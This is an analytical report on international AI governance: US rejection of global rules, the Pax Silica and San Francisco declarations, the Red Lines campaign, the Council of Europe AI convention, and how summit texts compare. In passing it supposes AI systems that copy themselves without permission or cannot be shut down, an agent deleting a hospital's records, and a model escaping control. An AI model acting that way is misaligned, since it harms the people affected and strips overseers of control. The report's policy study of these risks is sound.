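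Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made this case to the UN Security Council in September 2025. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, summarized his message as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said "we totally reject global governance of AI", the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. By September 2026 Trump was calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026). The same week, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

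### Why officials oppose global rules

One argument is that rules slow down useful technology. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the partnership programme, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control". If a large group of governments had to renegotiate a testing rule whenever a new kind of model appeared, the rule would probably always be out of date.

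But UN officials have not proposed anything so centralised. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Americans in 2025 that the UN's mechanisms were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states, as NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The risk management framework that Guterres wants would also be non-binding. American officials could reply that voluntary wording tends to become binding, and the OECD's definition of AI did end up in EU law.

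Vance's point about incumbents rests partly on the fact that a fixed cost weighs more heavily on small companies. If a mandatory safety evaluation cost $5 million per model, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would avoid most of this problem, because few start-ups can afford to build them. It is still reasonable to suspect that incumbents want rules for their own benefit, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both asked the Security Council for safeguards in September 2026, though they may have been sincere.

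Officials worry most about China. At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg described a race on three fronts: making the best technology, making American-led systems "the global default", and securing supply chains against rivals who use dependency "as a leash". On this view, a rule that slowed American developers while China ignored it would give China the lead. This is a strong objection to one-sided restraint but a weaker one to limits that both countries could verify, although nobody has yet shown how to verify them reliably. The administration sees some value in arrangements with China. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the two governments had discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents.

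US officials also argue that oversight belongs to nations. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, an example of the approach they prefer, allows developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and rules out any mandatory licence. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing and gives the government's main AI evaluators no clear role. Helberg also wants other countries to define sovereignty as the ability to contribute to the next breakthrough ("innovation sovereignty") rather than control of every layer of technology within their borders ("digital sovereignty"). A country that accepts this definition will normally keep buying many of those layers from the United States and its partners.

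### The Pax Silica Declaration

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI depends on. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Ten more partners signed around the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24. Five were from Latin America (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the others were Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

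The *Pax Silica Declaration* sets out its members' "shared vision" of economic partnership. They encourage joint work on every part of the supply chain, including frontier models, computing power, chips, transport and minerals. They favour reducing "excessive dependencies" and coordinating against dumping and overcapacity, and they consider it important to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They intend to take complementary actions "as appropriate", the same qualification that weakened much of the Hiroshima code.

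The declaration is not binding and contains no safety principles for developers. Members recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity, but do not explain what makes a system trustworthy.

The text also changed slightly as the group grew. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a paragraph in which members recall Trump's wish for American leadership in "a new era of international economic diplomacy". A copy published by the Lithuanian government lacks that paragraph. Its removal may have made the declaration easier for new members to accept, since the rest of the text treats them as equals.

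### The joint statement on AI opportunity

At the June summit the United States and 34 other governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which comes closer to a set of AI principles. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation that lets companies test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting their AI technology together. They want to attract private investment in data centres and advance both open-source and closed models.

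So the administration accepts common principles for AI, provided they encourage development. Its 34 partners agreed on how governments should approach regulation, a subject Kratsios wants to keep away from international bodies. But in this case the United States chose the partners and proposed no institution to supervise them. The wording is also loose enough that a regulator in Berlin could call almost any rule pro-innovation if it made customers more willing to trust AI.

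### The San Francisco Declaration

The November accord, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, is more specific. The United States signed it on 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported objections in the EU.

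The signatories agreed to protect two classes of assets, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

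Helberg argues for the accord on the grounds that the knowledge to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. If thieves steal the design in one country, the others lose too. Much like the UN, he argues from shared risk, but he means the theft and disruption of technology rather than harm from the technology itself.

Members have not yet agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of export restrictions, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha. Funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids worth up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small American outlet Bureaucracy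 Times, could not establish how much of the fund the government had spent or whether anyone had won the Panama contract.

### Trusted partners instead of like-minded countries

American officials usually speak of "trusted" or "aligned" partners, which is very different from the Hiroshima idea of countries that share democratic values.

| Text | Signatories | Shared values or aims it names |
|---|---|---|
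| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 members | Democracy and human rights, among others |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Trust, complementary technology, shared interests and prosperity |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Prosperity and independence |

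Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the AI Opportunity statement mentions democracy or human rights. A partner qualifies mainly by having something the supply chain needs and being willing to protect it. Panama, for example, has ports and a canal, and the Netherlands makes advanced chipmaking machines. Members do not have to be friendly with each other. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies* (2026) reported that Helberg had noted with pride that both Israel and Qatar are members, whose relationship is deeply hostile.

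This membership test is more candid than that of the Hiroshima Friends Group, which includes one-party states, but it doesn't fully explain who belongs. The new members listed by Tanner and colleagues, together with those named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), make up all 24 signatories in June. Canada, France and Italy are not among them, although the EU's signature at least partly covers France and Italy. Canada has large mineral deposits and a long record in AI research, so its absence probably has more to do with politics than with supply chains.

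The G7 is no longer the core of the American coalition. Only three of its seven members signed in San Francisco, the same number as the Gulf states and Israel combined.

### Can partners count on American models?

The Pax Silica members promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The United States tested that promise six months later, on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Trump's executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement only ten days before the withdrawal.

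Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. For example, a company in Munich that had built its software on one of the two models would have had to replace the model immediately, and the German government would have had no agreed procedure for objecting. If AI oversight is left to nations, as officials insist, the country where the leading developers are based will in practice make the most important decisions.

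Even Britain, a close ally, had a similar problem when Washington for a time asked American labs to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute. Partners that fear another interruption could turn to Chinese models with downloadable weights, which no government can easily withdraw. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios promised allies a share in the benefits of American AI, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models.

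The administration's answer has been brief. At the June summit Helberg defended a "careful, deliberate" release of the most powerful models but did not answer questions about Anthropic, according to The National. Caution has some merit, because partners would also suffer if a dangerous model escaped control or fell into the wrong hands. The interruption lasted only 19 days, and ten new partners joined Pax Silica while the models were still unavailable. But joining required little of them, so it is weak evidence that they regard American supply as reliable. A promise of notice, published criteria or a right to consultation would address the worry better, but none of the Pax Silica texts of 2025 and June 2026 contains any of these.

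### Europe's doubts and China's objections

European governments were divided over the San Francisco text before it was signed. Euronews reported concerns about vague definitions, the risk to the EU's freedom to regulate, and the word "superintelligence", which the administration now often uses for AI in general. If the definition of "sensitive technology" includes nearly everything used to make a chip, for example, the Dutch government could face pressure over a wide range of exports by ASML, the country's maker of chipmaking machines.

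Even so, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gave practical reasons for joining in June, including more secure silicon supplies and new opportunities for European business. Guancha, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign the November text as well. The EU kept its AI Act when it accepted the earlier declaration, so it is worried about what the working groups may ask for later.

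China complains that the coalition divides the world. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called it an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain. The State Department had answered a similar charge in December 2025, saying in a statement carried by LatestLY that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", and the San Francisco signatories did not name China. But Helberg's talk of a race and of American systems as the global default makes that reply hard to accept in full. Still, Pax Silica does not stop its members from working with China, as Kazakhstan showed by signing the WAICO agreement.

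Other critics think the coalition is too weak rather than too aggressive. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it better placed than the alternatives. The lack of binding rules is unlikely to trouble the administration, which wanted a partnership without them. The lack of focus is a more serious problem, because members cannot protect a supply chain together until they agree on which parts to protect.

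Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The United States is isolated on safety rules but not on economic cooperation, as Britain's conduct shows. In September Britain's foreign secretary told the Security Council that the country would seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20, and in November Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration. Britain evidently sees the American partnership as a way to secure chips and investment, not as a substitute for the rules that Washington rejects.

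## The case for binding law over voluntary principles

The US government fears that international AI rules could become binding, but many campaigners object that the existing rules are voluntary. They think governments have published enough declarations, and that another will change little unless someone can enforce it.

### The demand for red lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The organisers now list over 300.

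A red line is a flat prohibition, which goes further than a promise to manage a risk. The organisers give examples without endorsing a particular list. Governments might ban anyone from handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. They might also ban developers from building systems that can copy themselves without human permission, or that nobody could shut down immediately if humans lost control of them.

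The organisers want to build on the summits. At Seoul, companies accepted that some risks are intolerable, but each company decides which ones. The organisers want governments to agree on shared limits, write them into a treaty and national law, and have an independent technical body check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. They argue that without a treaty, companies could move to whichever country had the weakest rules. They accept starting with like-minded countries and suggest that members of the Hiroshima process could form a first coalition.

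The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, is more impatient. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed world leaders' calls that September for pacing and coordination but wanted "practical solutions". Aguirre said every country should immediately license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A government could do all of this without a treaty, although a small country that shut out a foreign developer would have little influence on what the developer built.

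Chatham House also thinks the existing forums have achieved little, but doubts that binding rules can replace them soon. The United States has no incentive to accept international limits on companies it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A durable system may therefore emerge only after a crisis.

The Red Lines organisers reply that rival powers agreed on treaties against nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that a coalition of smaller powers banned landmines without the largest military powers. Two of their examples are weaker, because the Biological Weapons Convention still has no system for verifying compliance and the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which they also cite, is not binding.

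With less than a month to go, governments are not close to meeting the deadline. The framework Guterres called for, as reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (24 November 2026), would be voluntary. The organisers have held six workshops and talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries, but they name no government that has adopted a red line in response. They also count Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

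### Who negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty

Like-minded countries have concluded one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. All 46 member states helped draft it, along with the EU and eleven other states, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. Those eleven included Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. China, India and Russia did not take part.

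The Council of Europe set up a committee to study the idea in September 2019, and formal talks began in April 2022. Hoxtell (2025) gives the fullest history in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, drawing on interviews with people familiar with the negotiations. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, even though the United States was an observer without a vote. Because the EU was still working out its own AI Act, the Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining started the following spring and ended in March 2024.

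Governments kept campaigners, experts and companies out of the group that drafted the text. Officials told Hoxtell that this saved time and let states speak candidly after earlier leaks. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* relayed a different account from anonymous sources, who said the United States had pressed for the exclusion.

### What parties must do

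The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention concerns AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must adopt laws or other measures that uphold principles such as human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy.

Suppose a city welfare office uses AI to decide whose benefits to stop. The national government would have to ensure that the office documents the system, that people who lose their benefits can learn enough to contest the decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. It would also need rules for assessing the system's risks to human rights, and an independent body to oversee compliance. Many of these duties are qualified. For example, a party must provide remedies only "to the extent" that its other international obligations already require them.

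The drafters had public services and civil rights in mind more than the dangers discussed at Bletchley. The treaty does not cover research on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not ban any use of AI, and requires each party only to "assess the need" for a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with those values. If an unreleased model proved able to help build a biological weapon, its developer would find a clearer instruction to stop in the voluntary Seoul Commitments than in the treaty.

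### Private companies and national security

Parties must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a government can either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare which it will do when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its declaration at any time.

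By late October 2026, three signatories had made declarations about applying the treaty to companies, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the full set of obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. So if a bank's AI wrongly refuses someone a loan, the customer's protection could depend heavily on the country, even among countries that had ratified the treaty.

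PACE, the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, called this arrangement "a significant loophole". In a unanimous opinion on the draft, it urged all member states to apply the treaty fully to private companies. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned of "a blank check for Big Tech". The treaty is not quite that permissive, because it still requires every party to address the risks that companies create, but it sets no minimum standard for doing so.

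Parties also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence falls outside it altogether. An intelligence agency that used facial recognition to follow protesters could claim the security exemption. The agency would still have to obey other human rights law, but this treaty would place no further obligations on its government. In an open letter (ARTICLE 19, *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*), civil society groups asked negotiators to reject such blanket exemptions.

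### How compliance would work

Each party must report on its implementation within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, where member governments can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot impose fines. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party can leave at any time by giving notice. If it did so on 10 January, its obligations would end on 1 May.

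Commentators complained that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. That is true at the international level, but each country must give its oversight body the powers and resources it needs, and Hoxtell points out that national judges could use the treaty's principles when they apply domestic law. A determined court could do more with the treaty than with the Hiroshima code, though a government that wanted to do very little probably still could.

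### Signed but not in force

When the treaty opened for signature, the Council of Europe's secretary general hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly" (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). The first came 20 months later, when the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but only the EU had ratified it. Overheid.nl recorded no date of entry into force. Signing alone does not bind a state, and the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. Even if the four missing ratifications were all made in December, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027, and the first reports could come as late as 2029.

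Every G7 country has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, either directly or, for France, Germany and Italy, through the EU. So have 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Of the eleven non-member states that helped draft it, only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed.

Countries that did not help draft the convention cannot join yet, although PACE described it as open to all states worldwide. They can accede only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party approves inviting them. South Korea and Singapore, both in the Seoul leaders' group, would have to wait for an invitation.

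### What the concessions bought

Negotiators weakened the text in several places, and it was not always the Americans who asked.

| Subject | What the final text allows | Who wanted it | What happened to membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Each party chooses how to deal with them | The United States, with Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK | All five signed, none has ratified |
| National security | Parties may leave it out | EU governments, against American wishes | The EU signed and ratified |
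| Unreleased research | Mostly outside the treaty | Governments in general | No visible effect on a particular country |
| Level of detail | Broad principles that countries apply in their own way | The Commission, many EU governments and the United States | 20 states and the EU signed |

The dispute over companies nearly ended the talks. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported a stalemate at the January 2024 session and said the five countries in the first row had threatened to stay out if the treaty applied to private companies. They wanted companies covered only if a government opted in, while the EU wanted them covered unless a government opted out. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, partly because Congress had not passed a law on private uses.

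The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it so that a country such as China could not join without accepting limits on its security services. But EU governments had just exempted national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. Agreement on values did not settle either question, and governments mainly protected their domestic positions on both.

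The concession on companies persuaded all five countries that had threatened to stay out to sign. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* had warned that the treaty would lose power and reach without the United States, Canada and Japan. But the concession has produced no legal obligations so far. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* had already said it was difficult to imagine the US Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely.

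Still, the private-sector dispute cannot explain all of the delay. Norway accepted the strictest option for companies on the day the treaty opened for signature, but it has not ratified the treaty either.

EU governments could accept a weaker treaty because their companies would have to follow the AI Act regardless, and complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. People in countries without such a law lost the most from the weaker text. American companies seem to have noticed early that the text would require little of them. Hoxtell found that private-sector attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft.

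### The reply from defenders of voluntary texts

Defenders of voluntary principles can argue that such principles take less time to agree on. The G7 produced the Hiroshima principles and code in about five months. The Council of Europe took five years to go from its first committee to a treaty that countries could sign, and more than two years later the treaty still binds nobody.

Voluntary texts are also easier to correct. The OECD Council changed its definition of AI in November 2023 with a single decision. Every party to the convention has to accept an amendment, so each new member adds a possible veto. In a 2021 consultation on the treaty, some respondents, particularly from companies and technical communities, worried that rigid rules would not keep up with the technology. The drafters responded by writing principles that do not depend on any particular technology. According to Hoxtell,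 this approach has kept the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime useful for decades. But principles this broad cannot specify which tests a developer should run before releasing a model.

Soft rules can also serve as a basis for law. The convention's definition of AI comes from the OECD, and some of Hoxtell's interviewees valued voluntary principles as a foundation for later regulation. The Council of Europe uses both kinds of instrument. To help governments apply the convention, it published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. Countries can use HUDERIA without signing the convention, and thirty took part in a training session on it in June 2025, almost a year before the first ratification.

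This last argument depends on governments moving from principles to law. The G7 meant the Hiroshima code to serve until governments had written fuller rules, but the US government has since decided that it does not want international ones. Campaigners see this as the danger of a voluntary text, because governments can treat a temporary arrangement as final. The campaigners' alternative, a binding treaty, has a similar weakness. Ratification stalled, so the treaty bound no country, and those most eager for strict rules could have adopted them at home in the meantime.

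Binding rules also need regulators who can enforce them. Chatham House reports that the EU set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. Regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers report or agree to show them, much as they would under a voluntary code.

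## Do the texts state the same principles?

Governments can follow a voluntary or binding rule together only if they mean the same thing by it. The Hiroshima code, the GPAI declarations, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts share much of their vocabulary but have less in common on what a developer or a government should do.

### Five matters side by side

The table covers the code of conduct, the three declarations that GPAI ministers issued between December 2023 and December 2024, the Bletchley Declaration with the separate statement on testing, and the Seoul texts, including the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

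| Matter | Hiroshima code | GPAI declarations | Bletchley | Seoul | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies test at several points, particularly before release, with outside help | Not mentioned | Declaration: developers test, no timing given. Testing statement: outsiders test before and after release | Ministers: governments promote outside evaluations. Companies: assess models before release | Same idea, different testers |
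| Incident reporting | Companies share reports with each other, governments and researchers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the Declaration | Leaders: governments may monitor incidents | Same word, different tasks |
| Risk thresholds | None | Not mentioned | None; countries may classify risks themselves | Ministers: plan to identify thresholds. Companies: each sets its own | Same word, different meanings |
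| Human rights and democratic values | Both | Both | Human rights only | Leaders: both. Ministers: human rights only. Companies: neither | Close match, except on democracy |
| Help for poorer countries | Support for UN development goals | Access to resources, skills and infrastructure | Support for building capacity | Narrower digital divides, joint research and training | Similar aims, no amounts |

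The texts match most closely in their wording on values. The G7 asked developers in its code to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. GPAI ministers reaffirmed all three in Belgrade and added individual liberty. Leaders at Seoul promised to protect and promote the three values in the G7 code, according to the declaration published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

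But the G7 placed a duty on companies, GPAI's ministers described what their governments had in common, and the Seoul leaders named a purpose of cooperation. Only the G7's version gives an auditor much to check, because the code also lists threats to democratic values among the risks to consider in testing. For example, an auditor could ask whether a company had tested how easily its chatbot writes false election news.

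The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights three times, but neither it nor the later Seoul Ministerial Statement mentions democracy. Governments as different as China's and Saudi Arabia's accepted the declaration. Almost any government will therefore accept the phrase "human rights", at least in a non-binding text, while "democratic values" comes closer to identifying the like-minded group.

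Some phrases recur almost exactly. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in the Hiroshima code, all three GPAI declarations, and the leaders' and ministers' texts from Seoul, though not in the Bletchley Declaration. None of these texts defines it. The UN General Assembly also used the phrase in the title of a resolution it adopted by consensus, so the phrase is hardly a sign of special agreement among democracies.

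Other matches show governments copying from each other. At Bletchley, countries resolved to work together "in an inclusive manner" on trustworthy AI that "supports the good of all". Six weeks later GPAI ministers in New Delhi used both phrases in a sentence that cited the Bletchley Declaration.

The most useful match is between the Hiroshima code and the Seoul Commitments, which AGORA has archived. Both ask companies to publish their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This wording is specific enough that a company could largely satisfy both with one report describing what its model can do, where it fails and what people should not use it for.

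### Where one word has several meanings

All the texts that deal with testing give developers some responsibility for it, but they differ on who else takes part. In the Seoul Commitments, for example, companies promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which lets a company rely mostly on its own results. The only principle they all share is that developers should test their models. This is real agreement, but it leaves open whether developers must let anyone else test them.

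The difference over incidents is larger. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. Under the Hiroshima code, the developer should share information about the incident with other developers and, as appropriate, with public authorities. At Seoul, leaders listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among steps their governments might take together. A government institute could add the hospital case to its statistics, but the leaders' text includes no request that the developer report it. Neither text defines an incident, so two countries could count different events as incidents.

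Even within the Seoul summit, "threshold" had two meanings. Ministers used it for the point at which a risk would be severe without safeguards, while companies used it for the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. A company could therefore agree with ministers that a model poses a severe risk and still decide that the risk is tolerable.

For example, a company might set its threshold at helping with a chemical attack that could kill thousands. A model that gave terrorists meaningful help with a smaller attack would then meet the ministers' description of a severe risk but fall below the company's threshold.

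Governments mostly agreed on the goal for poorer countries. The Hiroshima code mentions the UN's development goals and "global benefit" but not developing countries, although G7 leaders wrote in their accompanying statement that they wanted to close digital divides. GPAI gave the most detail. In 2023 its ministers recognised a need for fair access to resources and supported building skills, infrastructure and rules for managing risk in low- and middle-income countries.

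None of these texts includes a sum of money or a deadline for this help. In July 2024 GPAI ministers wrote of divides "within and between countries", and the Seoul leaders used nearly the same words. A rich government could reduce the divide within its own country, for example by improving internet access in its villages, without helping countries such as Kenya or Peru.

GPAI's omission of testing and incident reports does not necessarily mean that its members opposed them. GPAI existed to run practical projects, and many of its members had already accepted language on testing at Bletchley. A missing clause is evidence of disagreement only if someone proposed it and others refused, and the declarations do not record such refusals. However, a country that belongs only to GPAI has not agreed to anything on these points.

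### What studies of larger collections found

Before any of these texts existed, researchers had noticed that AI guidelines could use the same words to mean different things. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18, while professional bodies, universities and others had written most of the rest. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued its own.

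"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" sorts related terms from 84 documents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, preventing harm in 60, responsibility in 60, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in six.

Jobin and colleagues found disagreement about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. On transparency, for instance, some documents called for publishing source code, and others for disclosing a system's limits or who was responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Some aims also conflicted. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who control their own data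 may refuse to supply it.

The counts probably overstate agreement because the categories were broad. "Preventing harm" covered safety, security and precaution, among other terms. A guideline about hackers and one about emotional distress would both count towards the 60 documents, although a company could follow either and ignore the other.

The sample predates the Hiroshima and summit texts, but their treatment of transparency follows the same pattern. GPAI ministers listed a lack of transparency as a concern in 2023, and governments at Bletchley encouraged it, whereas the G7 specified what developers should publish and when.

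Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about intergovernmental texts in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* They studied 13 documents, eight from EU bodies, and coded six by hand, including the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act. Of the 75 concepts they found in those six, 18 appeared in all of them.

The shortest list of concepts, from the Council of Europe's convention, had 30 entries, so at most 30 concepts could have appeared in every document. The 18 that did are 60% of that maximum, though only 24% of all 75 concepts. There is some doubt about the sample, because the paper's description of its method lists a UN report where its results table has the convention.

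Golpayegani and colleagues also warn of "same terminology, different values", giving "trustworthy" and "human-centric" as examples. They found that the OECD, the G20 and the UN aligned on many topics, while the Council of Europe and UNESCO, like the EU, put more emphasis on vulnerable groups. This split does not separate like-minded countries from the rest. The G20 includes China and Russia, yet its text was closer to the OECD's than the Council of Europe's was, partly because the G20 took its principles from the OECD.

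*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official texts from the EU, the United States and China by mapping which words occur near each other. "Safety" and "risk" appear in all three sets of texts, but the terms around them differ and reflect different ways of governing. Even the EU and the United States, both in the like-minded group, attach different ideas to the same words.

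Governments also tend to introduce the subject in similar ways. Natorski found three recurring ideas in multilateral texts: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. These ideas appear in UN and OECD documents, and the Bletchley Declaration mentions both "enormous global opportunities" and "significant risks". A government can accept all three ideas without agreeing to any particular rule.

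Shared wording can also disappear from one summit to the next. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the declaration from the 2026 New Delhi summit contains neither "risk" nor "safety", the two words Bletchley's signatories stressed most. It mentions only that "potential security aspects remain important" and favours voluntary measures and technical tools.

### Turning principles into scores

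Guey and colleagues tried to measure these differences. They coded fifteen instruments and institutions for their emphasis on seven families of principles, giving each family 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the families into a single index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The EU's AI Act has the lowest score, −2.0. It must have received 1 for rights, 1 for safety and 0 for everything else, because only (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) gives −2.0.

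| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Emphasis on closing the global divide, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 1 |
| Bletchley | −1.0 | 0 |
| Seoul | −0.5 | 1 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 2 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | +2.0 | 2 |

All four like-minded forums or summits fall on the rights-and-safety side, within one point of each other, while the proposed Chinese-led organisation is at least 2.5 points from any of them. The OECD principles also score −1.0, as expected, since the others borrowed from them. This supports the view that the four share a general direction. But Seoul is closer to the UN's new bodies than to Hiroshima, so the index does not clearly separate like-minded texts from universal ones.

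The index measures balance rather than strength. A text can score higher by adding material on help for poorer countries without cutting anything on safety. This may explain much of the difference between Seoul and Bletchley, since the Seoul texts have more on development and are also more specific about dangerous capabilities. The scores therefore don't show that governments cared less about safety at Seoul.

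Texts with opposite priorities can also receive the same total. A text concerned only with rights would score −1.0, and so would one concerned only with safety. Fifteen combinations of the five values produce that score. GPAI and Bletchley both score −1.0, although GPAI's founders stressed human rights and democratic values and the Bletchley signatories concentrated on frontier risks. The paper prints only the totals, with the full coding in a separate dataset, so readers cannot tell from its main table whether the two scores arose in the same way.

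The scale is also lopsided. It has three positive themes and two negative ones, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. That score would suggest the text favours sovereignty and development, even though it gave full weight to rights and safety too. This could explain UNESCO's +1.0.

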